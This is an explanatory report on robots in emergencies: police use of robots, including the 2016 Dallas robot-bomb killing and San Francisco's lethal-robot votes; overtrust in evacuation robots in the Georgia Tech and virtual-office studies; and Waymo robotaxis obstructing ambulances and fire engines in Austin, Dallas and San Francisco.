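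The evidence for deterrence was also weak. Lozano said that crime had gone down in the patrol zone, but he based this mainly on how rarely police had to ask for footage. According to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*, which draws on public records, the city was paying $8,000 a month for a machine that could store pedestrians' faces and scan number plates. The robot was thus better equipped to record Guebara than to help her. Lozano gave NBC News a lower cost of $60,000 to $70,000 a year. Knightscope later stressed that the K5 was less smart and less connected than earlier publicity had suggested, according to the security company Bitdefender's blog.

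### The decision to kill in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a former Army reservist, shot at police during a Black Lives Matter protest in Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) places the end of the standoff on the second floor of a community college, where police had cornered him. Statements by the police chief, David Brown, give the sequence of decisions:

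1. Negotiators spoke to Johnson by telephone. Brown said the talks lasted several hours, while The Washington Times (2016) gives about two. Johnson laughed at the police, asked how many officers he had hit and said he wanted to get more, according to the Dallas Observer.
2. The talks broke down, and Johnson and the police exchanged gunfire.
3. Brown decided that trying to arrest or shoot Johnson would be too dangerous, as Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016) reports. He told the commanders of his tactical unit to come up with another plan.
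4. The commanders proposed sending in the bomb-disposal robot with an explosive, and Brown approved it.
5. Officers steered the robot to Johnson by remote control and detonated the explosive, which killed him.

Experts told The Texas Tribune (2016) that American police had never killed anyone with a robot before.

The robot reduced the danger to officers in the Dallas operation, but Brown and his officers made all the decisions. A rule that a human must make every decision to kill would therefore have allowed the operation. International talks on "killer robots" mostly concern weapons that select their own targets, so even a successful treaty might not cover this kind of police use.

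### Whether it protected officers

Brown said that other options "would have exposed our officers to great danger" (The World, 2016). This is hard to dispute as an argument against storming the building, because Johnson had a gun and cover and had already killed five officers that night. At a later news conference, Brown said that the decision had not been an ethical dilemma for him, according to the Associated Press.

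But the police had another alternative besides storming the building. Johnson was cornered and wounded, and they could have pulled back and waited for him to tire, surrender or lose consciousness. Brown's defenders can answer that officers would still have had to stay close enough to keep Johnson from escaping, and that he might have shot one of them. Brown also said that Johnson had material for explosives, so keeping a distance might not have kept the officers safe.

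Some invented numbers show what this disagreement depends on. Suppose that waiting carries a 2% chance that the gunman kills someone else, and a 30% chance that he dies anyway, perhaps in a final exchange of fire. The robot kills him for certain and endangers no one else. If $k$ is the weight given to his life compared with another person's, the robot does less expected harm when

$$k < 0.02 + 0.3k,$$

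which means that $k$ must be below about 0.03. Killing him is then justified only if his life counts for less than 3% of anybody else's. If the chance that he kills someone rises to 50%, the cut-off rises to 0.71, and above 70% the robot does less harm even if all lives count equally. People who disagree about Dallas may therefore agree about the value of a gunman's life and differ over how dangerous another hour of waiting would have been. The public statements don't settle that.

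### When the officer is not in the room

The US Supreme Court held in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) that courts should judge police force by whether it was reasonable in the circumstances. One of the main factors is whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others. An officer who shoots an armed man from a doorway can say that she would otherwise have died, but an operator steering a robot from behind a wall usually can't, because the robot removes the danger on which such claims often rest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2022), a digital-rights group, adds that courts have often under-enforced the requirement of imminent danger even for ordinary police weapons.

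The test also covers threats to people other than the robot's operator. A gunman may be about to shoot a hostage, or an officer guarding the only exit, while the operator is safe. In such a case, the police should be able to say who was in danger and why that person couldn't move out of range. A hostage can't leave, but officers often can, unless leaving would expose the people behind them.

Distance may also affect judgement. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, worries that officers who use an armed robot "may not appreciate the gravity of what they're doing" (quoted in CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*). But distance could also improve judgement, because an officer who isn't afraid for her own life can wait for a better look at what the suspect is holding. We can't tell from one killing which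 effect is larger. The department's rules probably matter, because officers who aren't allowed to kill with the robot can use the extra time only to watch and talk.

### San Francisco votes twice

The Dallas police chief made the decision within a night, but in California elected officials now have to consider such uses in advance. The governor signed Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481) on 30 September 2021, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026). The law requires police forces to get approval for a written policy on military-style equipment, including remotely piloted ground and air vehicles. It doesn't forbid lethal robots, but a force that wants to use one has to seek approval in public.

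On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 for a policy that let the city's police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, to save lives. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief, William Scott, called this "a last resort option" and cited the danger of mass violence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that police might interpret words such as "critical" or "exigent" broadly enough to bring armed robots to a protest.

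After a week of protest, the board reversed itself. On 6 December it voted unanimously to ban lethal use temporarily and sent the question back to a committee, according to Fortune (2022). Oakland's police had proposed a similar policy that October and dropped it within a week.

The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted in 2026, still includes the ban: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." It permits robots in training, arrests, critical incidents, urgent situations, searches under a warrant and checks on suspicious devices. Operators must first complete a six-week FBI course on hazardous devices, and the department must log every deployment. The ban restricts how officers use the robots, but the robots can still do harm, since the same policy covers a tool that officers can attach to a robot to break open suspected bombs.

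AB 481 also requires annual reports, which show how police use the robots. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the department owns 17 robots, five of which don't work. In 2025 officers used small throwable robots seven times to find suspects during high-risk operations and searches, and used the others only in training. The department recorded no injuries or complaints, but these are its own figures, and seven uses are too few to measure safety. The figures also don't rule out a future attack like the one in Dallas, the case Scott had in mind. They do suggest that police can find robots useful in their ordinary work without having permission to kill with them.

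### Company pledges and unfinished laws

Some manufacturers have set their own limits. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter promising not to weaponise their robots, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* reports that Boston Dynamics also makes its customers accept terms of sale that prohibit weaponising its robots. Such terms can restrain a police force even where no law prohibits arming robots.

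However, a pledge covers only the companies that sign it. San Francisco's police robots come from Remotec, QinetiQ, iRobot and Recon Robotics, none of which is among the signatories that Mondaq names. Companies can also change their minds. In June 2026 EFF drew attention to an interview with Adam Bry, head of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones. Bry said it had been a mistake to let people believe that Skydio would stop the military from arming its drones. His comments were about military use, but EFF is concerned because police forces buy from the same company and have few laws to restrain them.

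Legislators have disagreed mainly about whether the police should be exempt:

- Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, which would have banned making, selling or operating a robot equipped with a weapon. It had no exception for law enforcement, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because he thought it would prevent beneficial police uses.
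- The Massachusetts House voted 155 to 1 for a bill that bans armed robots and also bans using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat, would need a warrant where the constitution requires one, and would have to report their use. The bill was before a Senate committee in June 2026.
- New York City's police policy forbids arming robots, CBS News reports. A council member, Jennifer Gutierrez, has proposed making the ban permanent and extending it to any use of a robot likely to injure someone. Her bill doesn't apply to drones.

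The Massachusetts exception for imminent threats could reopen the argument over Dallas, because Brown would certainly have said that Johnson was an imminent threat. An exception that requires danger to a person who cannot get away would be narrower and easier to check afterwards.

Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told Governing that robots and drones are quickly becoming mainstream police tools, but Matthew Guariglia of EFF told the magazine that most departments have no policies on using them. Guariglia (November 2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from armed police robots. San Francisco's policy is at least a local exception.

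The city's ban is also limited to deadly force. EFF wants rules to forbid robots and drones from causing any bodily harm, including with pepper spray, rubber bullets or stun guns. It cites Campus Guardian Angel, a company that planned to pilot drones in Georgia and Florida schools in autumn 2026. The drones can crash into a gunman or shoot irritants at him. EFF notes that the company's demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and asks what happens if a gunman fires at a small moving drone with fleeing children behind it.

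The best argument against such a wide ban is that police might use a robot to fire an irritant when an officer would otherwise have shot at the suspect. But they might also use it instead of talking for another half-hour, and that would not make the suspect safer. A department that wants an exception for irritants should have to record, each time it uses one, what its officers would otherwise have done.

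### Carrying a phone or a tourniquet

A robot can also help end a standoff by delivering something useful. In 2015 police in San Jose, California, used one to bring a phone and a pizza to a man with a knife who was threatening to jump from a bridge, and they later took him into custody alive. Delivering a phone this way can restart a conversation without anyone coming within reach of a weapon. In Dallas the two sides could already talk, so a phone would not have solved the problem.

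A newer possible use is delivering medical supplies. In 2026 the science directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested a robot called Cerberus in El Paso, Texas. It is a Boston Dynamics Spot with cameras, an arm and communications equipment, and responders move it by remote control, according to the department's announcement in Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026). In one scenario, the robot was to deliver emergency medical supplies inside a multi-storey building while responders stayed back, as ExecutiveGov reports. In another, it carried sensors into places that might be hazardous. The testers also worked with a helicopter to see how they could transport the robot.

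In a separate test in El Paso, tactical teams tried body-worn radios that form their own network, and linked them to the older radios that many public safety services use. Byung Hee Kim, the programme manager, said that teams may have to work deep inside buildings where coverage is unreliable. A medical robot has the same problem, because it is of little use to a casualty if it loses contact before reaching him.

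Neither account gives delivery times or success rates, so the tests show what DHS hopes to use the robot for but not how well it works. Supplies also help only if someone uses them. The Swedish drones often brought a defibrillator that nobody used, and a wounded officer alone in a corridor may be unable to put on a tourniquet. A medic should be able to see the officer through the robot's camera and explain how to apply it, and the supplies should be easy to open with one hand.

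Lethal robots could make these deliveries harder. A suspect who knows about Dallas has reason to fear a police robot, even one that is only carrying a phone, and may shoot at it or refuse to go near it. There is no good evidence on how often this happens, but a public ban like San Francisco's lets negotiators truthfully tell a suspect that police are not allowed to use robots to kill.

### Whose safety counts

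A police robot most directly benefits officers, because it goes where they would otherwise have to go, and that is a good reason to buy one. It should also make the police more patient, since they have less need to use force quickly when a robot makes the dangerous approach for them.

Someone bleeding in a room with a gunman may die during negotiations, so the robot should go in early to find victims, talk to them and bring supplies. The danger to a trapped victim is also the strongest reason for lethal force, much stronger than the danger to officers who can fall back.

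Bystanders need protection from the robot's mistakes as well as from the suspect. An operator sees only what the cameras show, and an explosive or a cloud of irritant can hurt people off camera. The commander should therefore confirm from another source that the area is clear before using any force. Bystanders may also come to the robot for help, so a tactical robot, like a patrol robot, needs a way to respond to them.

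A suspect's safety matters even if he has done something terrible, and he may be innocent. On the night of the Dallas shootings, police published a photograph of a man they called a suspect. He turned himself in, and they released him because he had nothing to do with the attack. A suspect may also be ill or confused, or may change his mind. Any robot that approaches a suspect should carry a two-way audio link, and the officer listening should have the authority to halt the operation if he tries to surrender.

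## Evacuation robots and people who follow them too readily

People leaving a burning building may follow a robot that is sending them the wrong way. Researchers call this overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. People may also make the opposite mistake, as when a suspect who fears a police robot refuses even a phone from it.

Evacuation robots are meant to help because people often evacuate buildings badly. They tend to leave through the door they came in by, and crowding at exits can kill. Alan Wagner, now at Pennsylvania State University, has worked on most of the experiments in this field, and his *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* cites the 100 deaths in the 2003 Station nightclub fire. Other people don't leave at all. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, some were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation,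 according to his 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. When the alarm sounds, a robot could drive to a corridor junction and direct people to a less crowded exit, whereas an ordinary exit sign keeps pointing the same way even if smoke has filled the route.

### The Georgia Tech experiment

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, tested whether people would follow an evacuation robot after watching it make mistakes. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students. The researchers told the volunteers they would follow a robot to a conference room and read an article for a comprehension test, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans* (2016). The researchers did not mention an emergency.

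The main experiment had 26 participants, who each received $10. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot* (2016) describes what happened:

1. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led the participant to the conference room, with a hidden researcher steering it. For 13 people it guided them efficiently. For the other 13 it went into the wrong room first and drove round in a circle twice.
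2. The participant filled in a survey and read the article with the door closed.
3. The researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm.
4. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The participant had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

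All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost.

The researchers then tested the remaining 16 people with robots that performed worse. Ten of them were in groups with a broken or immobilised robot. Some volunteers saw the robot stop moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Robinette counted only three of all 42 participants leaving by the marked exit (R&D World, 2016). Two of those three were in another group, so nine of the ten must have followed the robot.

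The robot pointed the six people in that other group to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Two squeezed past a couch to get in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit, according to Gizmodo. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) later reported in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that 27 of the 29 people whose robot had failed followed it or stood by it, which leaves two who went their own way rather than the three in the earlier account. The resulting figure of 93% includes two people who stood by the robot without following it, so it overstates how many obeyed.

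### Why they followed

Researchers at Georgia Tech suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. It had red lights and a sign on its side with an official-sounding name, and some participants cited the sign as a reason for following it. People may also assume that a robot in an emergency has information they lack, such as the location of the fire.

Time pressure could have had the same effect even if people had no special respect for robots. Wagner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions. Someone under stress may take the most obvious route without comparing it with others.

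A third possibility is that participants did not believe they were in danger. They gave the emergency low scores for realism, and several dismissed the risk as part of the experiment. A person who thinks the smoke is fake sees little risk in following the robot, and may do so to be helpful. However, Wagner and colleagues found that people followed whether or not they said the emergency had seemed realistic.

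Many participants may also have had no alternative in mind. Few noticed the exit sign, because they were looking at the robot. Wagner and colleagues doubt that this counts as trust, since their definition requires a person to take an avoidable risk on the robot.

Whether following was a mistake depends on what else the person could have done. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's exit is usable. Let $G$ be the harm from following the robot if it is right, $B$ the harm if it is wrong, and $N$ the harm from finding one's own way, with $G < N < B$. Following is the better choice when

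$$pG + (1-p)B < N, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B-N}{B-G}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $G$ is 1 and $B$ is 20. For someone who remembers a good exit, $N$ might be 3, and the robot is worth following only if it is right at least 89% of the time. For someone who knows no other way out, $N$ might be 15, and the robot needs to be right only 26% of the time. A robot that is right half the time is therefore worth following for the second person but not for the first.

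The 26 people in the main experiment had come in through a usable door a few minutes earlier. But the hallway they had used was smoky, so going back may have looked more dangerous than trying an unknown exit, and the robot was pointing to a real one. It is therefore debatable whether they trusted the robot too much. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the robot's direction was visibly bad, but only six people faced it. Two of them followed the robot, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

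### What the experiment could separate

The main experiment varied only how well the robot had performed earlier. Everyone in both groups followed the robot, so poor performance had no visible effect, but a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, there would be a 5.5% chance that all 13 people in that group followed it.

The experiment doesn't show whether people followed the robot because it seemed authoritative, because they felt pressed for time or because they felt safe, since everyone met a robot in the same staged emergency. No one had to choose an exit without a robot there. A useful comparison would replace the robot with a plain illuminated arrow pointing the same way. If everyone followed the arrow too, the result would have little to do with robots. A test with an unmarked robot would show how much the words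 on its side mattered.

In a study by Booth and colleagues (2017), described by Wagner and colleagues, a robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked people to let it in. They didn't know they were in an experiment, and there was no alarm. About 80% of individuals opened the door when the robot appeared to be delivering food. Fifteen people considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. People evidently defer to robots even without time pressure or the reassurance of a laboratory. But holding a door open is a small favour, and doesn't show that the same people would follow a robot through smoke.

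### Virtual buildings, where many people refused

In computer simulations, many people stopped using a robot guide after it made a mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had people find their way through a virtual maze and choose whether to use a robot guide. Wagner and colleagues later reported that one failure cut the number of people choosing the robot by 50% when the task was to survive an emergency, and by 30% when only a bonus of about a dollar was at stake.

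Nayyar and Wagner (2019), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, moved to a virtual office and added a crowd. They also compared two ways of guiding people. A "shepherding" robot leads a person all the way to the exit, while with "handoffs" each robot stays put and points to the next one. Wagner's review gives the share of people who followed:

| What the person had seen | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
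|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Robot made a mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both a mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

The crowd can't fully explain why these results differ from the Georgia Tech result. The virtual office condition closest to the physical experiment had no crowd and a pointing robot that had made a mistake. In that condition 19% of people followed the robot, while in the real hallway everyone did.

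One likely reason is that the real robot was standing in front of them. Wagner and colleagues cite a study in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them by video. People in the physical test could also smell the smoke, while those at a keyboard were in no danger. Wagner has argued that virtual tests may miss the physical experience of danger on which trust depends.

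The virtual studies also made the alternative to following the robot easier to notice. In the maze, the researchers asked people whether they wanted a robot. In the office, participants could see the crowd running towards another exit. The Georgia Tech participants had only a sign that few of them noticed. If this explains the difference, people will be quicker to reject a bad robot when they can see another way out, and a building's owner can make exits easier to see with better signs. Nobody can confirm this from the existing results because the experiments differed in too many other ways, including pay, recruitment and the robots themselves.

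People don't always follow physical robots either. Wagner's review describes a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues (2015) in which a real robot persuaded only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. This is closer to the virtual results with a crowd than to the Georgia Tech experiment, where each person had no crowd to copy. An evacuation robot may therefore have the most influence over people who are alone, who have nobody to point out its mistakes.

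Physical experiments are difficult to repeat. Ethics boards won't allow researchers to put people in real danger, and on a university campus, word soon spreads that the fire is fake. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) presents headsets as a compromise. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran a physical evacuation with 14 people for *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), and used the videos to build models that predict where evacuees will move. *Robot Guided Evacuation with Viewpoint Constraints* (2024) had a person follow a drone in the real world, mainly to test whether the guiding algorithm could handle noisy data. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) deals with how several robots should yield during an evacuation. The last three papers are not mainly about whether people follow a robot they have seen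 fail. In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still held that people tend to overtrust robots.

### What a robot should tell people

Robinette and colleagues concluded that a robot in a dangerous situation must either work perfectly or clearly show when it is malfunctioning. No robot works perfectly, so every evacuation robot needs a clear way to show that it is malfunctioning.

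Wagner's design principles are in tension. His first is that an evacuation robot must do no harm, and that having no robot is better than having one that adds to the danger. But he also wants robots to be authoritative, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore alarms. Authority makes people more likely to follow a robot's directions even when they are wrong. A robot should therefore look authoritative only while it has good evidence for the directions it is giving.

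Words alone can change how many people follow. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested four messages on 240 people in the virtual office, after the robot had made a mistake and while a crowd was running the other way. They took the figure for no message from their earlier experiment:

| Message | Share who followed |
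|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

With groups of this size, only the last two were clearly better than no message. The most persuasive message was false, because both exits were equally far away. People couldn't check it, so the study shows that a claim to knowledge persuades people, but not that they can tell good information from bad.

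A robot should tell evacuees only what it has checked and when it checked it. A message such as "East exit, clear two minutes ago" lets an evacuee weigh the robot's information against the smell of smoke. The message has to be short. In a second experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, with 120 people, a long explanation led no more people to follow the robot than a one-sentence version did, and it added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation. They did not test a message that gave the time of the last check, or one in which the robot admitted doubt.

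The time matters because a route that was clear can become blocked. Wagner points out that a robot with an old map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists, and he recommends testing the robots every year. During a fire, information goes out of date much sooner. Suppose that a clear route stays open for 30 minutes on average and is equally likely to become blocked in any minute. The chance that it is still open $t$ minutes after the last check is then

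$$p(t) = e^{-t/30}.$$

The robot's direction is worth following for 3.3 minutes for the person above who needs 89% confidence, and for 40 minutes for someone with no other exit in mind. Because the robot can't determine what each person remembers, it should recheck the route every few minutes. If it can't recheck, it should tell people that its information is old.

### Withdrawing guidance

Results from the follow-up groups at Georgia Tech suggest that a robot's breakdown isn't enough to stop people from following it. An experimenter's warning before the emergency also seems to have had little effect, and it may have come too early. In Wagner's virtual experiments on repairing trust, trust was 70% when the robot apologised or made a promise at the moment of decision, compared with 23% when it did so straight after its mistake. Timing might matter in the same way for warnings against following,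 but these experiments tested only attempts to regain trust.

A robot that becomes unsure should lower its arms, switch off its red lights and tell people to use the exit signs. If it only falls silent, some may wait beside it, as two people did outside the dark room. Its arms should also drop automatically if it loses power, because otherwise they could keep pointing. Engineers could test this cheaply by repeating the dark-room experiment with a robot that withdraws its direction as the person opens the door.

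Withdrawing too readily also has a cost, because someone who hears that the robot is unsure may go back to their desk. The robot should keep its advice to leave separate from its advice on the route. It can be certain that people must get out and still not know which stairs are safe. (In a shooting, people may need to stay where they are, and then the robot shouldn't tell anyone to leave unless the people in charge have decided so.)

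### When a firefighter disagrees

If a firefighter and a robot point in different directions, people should follow the firefighter, who may have just found that the stairs the robot still lists as clear are blocked. The robot should tell people this in advance, with a routine message such as "If a firefighter directs you, ignore me." The message shouldn't depend on the robot recognising a firefighter, since smoke may hide the uniform from its camera.

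Responders also need a way to redirect every robot in the building at once, and Wagner proposes letting them take control remotely. He recalls that on 11 September 2001, people in the World Trade Center heard loudspeaker announcements to return to their desks. That instruction was wrong, and robots could repeat the same error on every floor unless the incident commander can quickly change what they tell people.

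The Georgia Tech experiment and the virtual office studies included no firefighter, so they did not test whether people would stop following the robot and follow a firefighter instead. The crowd results are somewhat encouraging, because 78% of people ran with the other evacuees when the robot gave no message. But someone alone in a corridor may already have followed the robot out of sight before a firefighter arrives. Researchers could put an actor in firefighting gear at the other end of the hallway and see how many people turn round, with and without the robot's standing message.

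Firefighters may also overtrust the robots, as medics may overtrust a triage robot's report. Wagner warns that firefighters may feel less urgency to help if they believe robots are already leading everyone out. He suggests robots could count evacuees as they pass. A robot that does this should report "40 people passed me on the third floor" and never "third floor clear", because it hasn't checked whether anyone is still in the rooms.

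## Driverless cars that blocked ambulances and fire engines

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, have been stopping in the way of emergency crews in American cities since at least 2022. Most of the recent cases involve Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo had more than 3,000 cars in six US cities in early 2026.

### The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026

Shortly before two in the morning, a gunman opened fire at Buford's, a beer garden on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. Three victims died, and police shot the gunman dead. Counts of the injured differ mainly because they date from different days. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* gave 14, including a man still on life support. The Texas Tribune (2026) gave 13 after he died, so both figures describe the same 16 people killed or injured. The Austin Chronicle later gave 15 injured, an increase of two.

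The times below come from the Chronicle's report on a council committee meeting of 29 April, the ambulance chief's press conference, and a bystander's video that Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes. (FOX 7 Austin puts the first call at about 1:40, but the Tribune agrees with the Chronicle that it came just before two.)

| Time | What happened |
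|---|---|
| 1:58 am | The first emergency call came in |
| Within 57 seconds | Medics were at the scene |
| About 2:06 | A Waymo stopped sideways in Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which then took another route |
| 30 seconds into the video | A police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo |
| About 1 minute in | He got into the driver's seat |
| Just under 2 minutes in | He had switched off the automated system and driven the car into a parking garage |
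| Some minutes later | Four or five more Waymos stood at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances queuing behind them |

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that a rider had hailed the first car after the shooting. Near the pick-up point, the software identified a blocked road and began a U-turn. Another ambulance appeared during the turn, and the car "briefly yielded". The car was across the street when it yielded, so yielding left it in the ambulance's way, although each of these steps would have been reasonable on an ordinary night.

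Captain Christa Stedman of Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services said that the officer had followed established protocol and resolved the problem "without a significant impact to patient care or overall response operations" (Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*). She had good grounds for saying so, because medics were already with the victims when the car stopped and more than 20 units responded. The delay to one ambulance therefore mattered less than it would on most nights. A heart attack in a quiet suburb might get only one ambulance, and the same car could then delay all the help.

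Stedman spoke about one ambulance. At the April meeting, Battalion Chief Matt Holmes of the fire department described the queue at Guadalupe. The Waymos were standing in a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances. Firefighters and police officers waved them on for several minutes, through several traffic-light cycles, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. City officials repeated in April that the blockage on Nueces had not affected patients, but the published accounts don't include how long the ambulances at Guadalupe waited or whether anyone was inside them.

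A geofence, a virtual boundary that driverless cars may not cross, should have kept those cars away. Austin expects companies to draw one with a radius of about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency. Commander Roger Patterson of the ambulance service said that Waymo's was "significantly smaller". Council member Paige Ellis said in March that Waymo had taken about 30 minutes to keep its cars out as instructed. Waymo said that it had set up initial zones at once and enlarged them when it learned the scale of the attack. Both accounts could be true, because cars could still gather just outside a small early zone.

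Waymo did not attend the April meeting, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The company said it had already briefed more than 15 city officials and given them a detailed but confidential account that included planned improvements (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). The confidential briefings may have helped Austin, but other cities and outside engineers cannot use them to check what went wrong.

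### A badge number, a driveway and a traffic break

In late May 2026 a gas explosion destroyed part of an apartment building in the Oak Cliff district of Dallas and killed three people. A deputy constable, Jonathan Banda, found an empty Waymo standing sideways in a nearby street. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes his body-camera footage. Banda repeatedly told the car to "go forward" and reached in to grab the steering wheel. When a remote assistant came on the car's speakers, Banda said there was a fire round the corner and the car had to move. The assistant asked for a second, and more than 30 seconds later said the system seemed to have a problem. Banda offered to drive the car himself, but the assistant said he first needed Banda's agency and badge number. Banda got in and moved it anyway. The whole exchange took about three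 and a half minutes.

Waymo disputes that its car blocked anyone, saying that it was making a three-point turn and that other vehicles passed unimpeded. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the car as "partially blocking" the fire engines' route. Both accounts could be true, because a gap wide enough for a family car can be too narrow for a fire engine. The first fire crew had arrived before the explosion, so the car could only have delayed the reinforcements.

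Asking for a badge number first made sense as a rule against theft, because a company that lets anyone who claims to be an officer drive its cars will eventually let a thief drive one. But it was the wrong order at a fire. The car has cameras, the company knows where it is, and the assistant could have taken Banda's details while he was driving.

On 14 September 2026, an Austin fire engine with its lights flashing tried to turn into a hotel driveway and met an empty Waymo. A hotel guest filmed the slow standoff that followed, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* (2026), a short repost from another motoring site. Its headline says that a human supervisor had to intervene. The post doesn't give the standoff's duration or any comment from the fire department or Waymo, so it is evidence of little beyond the standoff itself.

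On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo kept moving when it should have stayed behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco Bay Area. California Highway Patrol officers were using their patrol cars to hold back all the lanes so that someone could clear the road ahead. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes the Waymo edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap to close it. The Waymo eventually stayed back with the other traffic, as the Highway Patrol confirmed in Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*.

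If the Waymo car had got through, it would have entered the stretch of road that officers were keeping empty for debris removal. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo about the incident, so the officers used their own cars as a barrier. California barred Waymo from its freeways five days later, but the regulator gave repeated incursions into construction zones as its reason (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

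Engineers can't fix all these cases by making the cars more or less cautious. A less cautious car might have finished its turn in Austin, but it might also have passed the patrol cars on the freeway.

### San Francisco's complaints in 2022 and 2023

Most of these problems appeared first in San Francisco. In April 2022 a fire engine on its way to a fire pulled into the opposite lane to get round a double-parked rubbish truck, and met a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. A human driver could have reversed, but the Cruise car stayed where it was until the rubbish truck's driver ran back and moved his truck.

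Cruise began charging for driverless rides in the city that June. Fortune (2023) reports that local officials had sent protest letters to the state regulator by January 2023, and that the companies called the letters a standard part of the process. It also quotes a post about six Cruise cars that had stood at one junction for 20 minutes.

The fire department kept its own log because the state tracked robotaxi collisions but not blocked streets. By June 2023 it held at least 39 reports, and Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco's fire chief is fed up with robotaxis* (2023) gives examples:

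- A car ran through emergency tape into a street full of storm-damaged electrical wires, and drove on past emergency vehicles with wires snarled round its roof sensors.
- Robotaxis twice blocked firehouse driveways, so that another station had to send an ambulance.
- A car stood still in a one-way street, and a fire engine had to back up and find another way to a burning building.
- One parked behind a fire engine while firefighters were unloading ladders from it, and another parked with a tyre on a hose.

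The companies offered training in how to deal with a stalled car. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, replied that her department answered 160,000 calls a year and had no time to look after a stalled car while responding to an emergency.

By August the log had grown to about 50 written reports, according to City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). The slides group the reports by whether the cars stopped and obstructed crews or fire stations, or intruded on emergency operations or nearly hit people and equipment while driving. General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, but Waymo's later cases fall into the same groups.

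### Recognising a siren, a hose and a raised hand

Robotaxis typically detect a siren with several microphones. If two of them are 1.5 metres apart, sound from one side reaches the nearer one about four thousandths of a second earlier, and the software can use the difference to estimate the siren's direction. Between tall buildings, an echo may be louder than the direct sound, in which case the software picks the wrong street. Flashing lights help to confirm the direction, but a single camera frame can capture them while they are off, so the software has to compare frames over a second or so.

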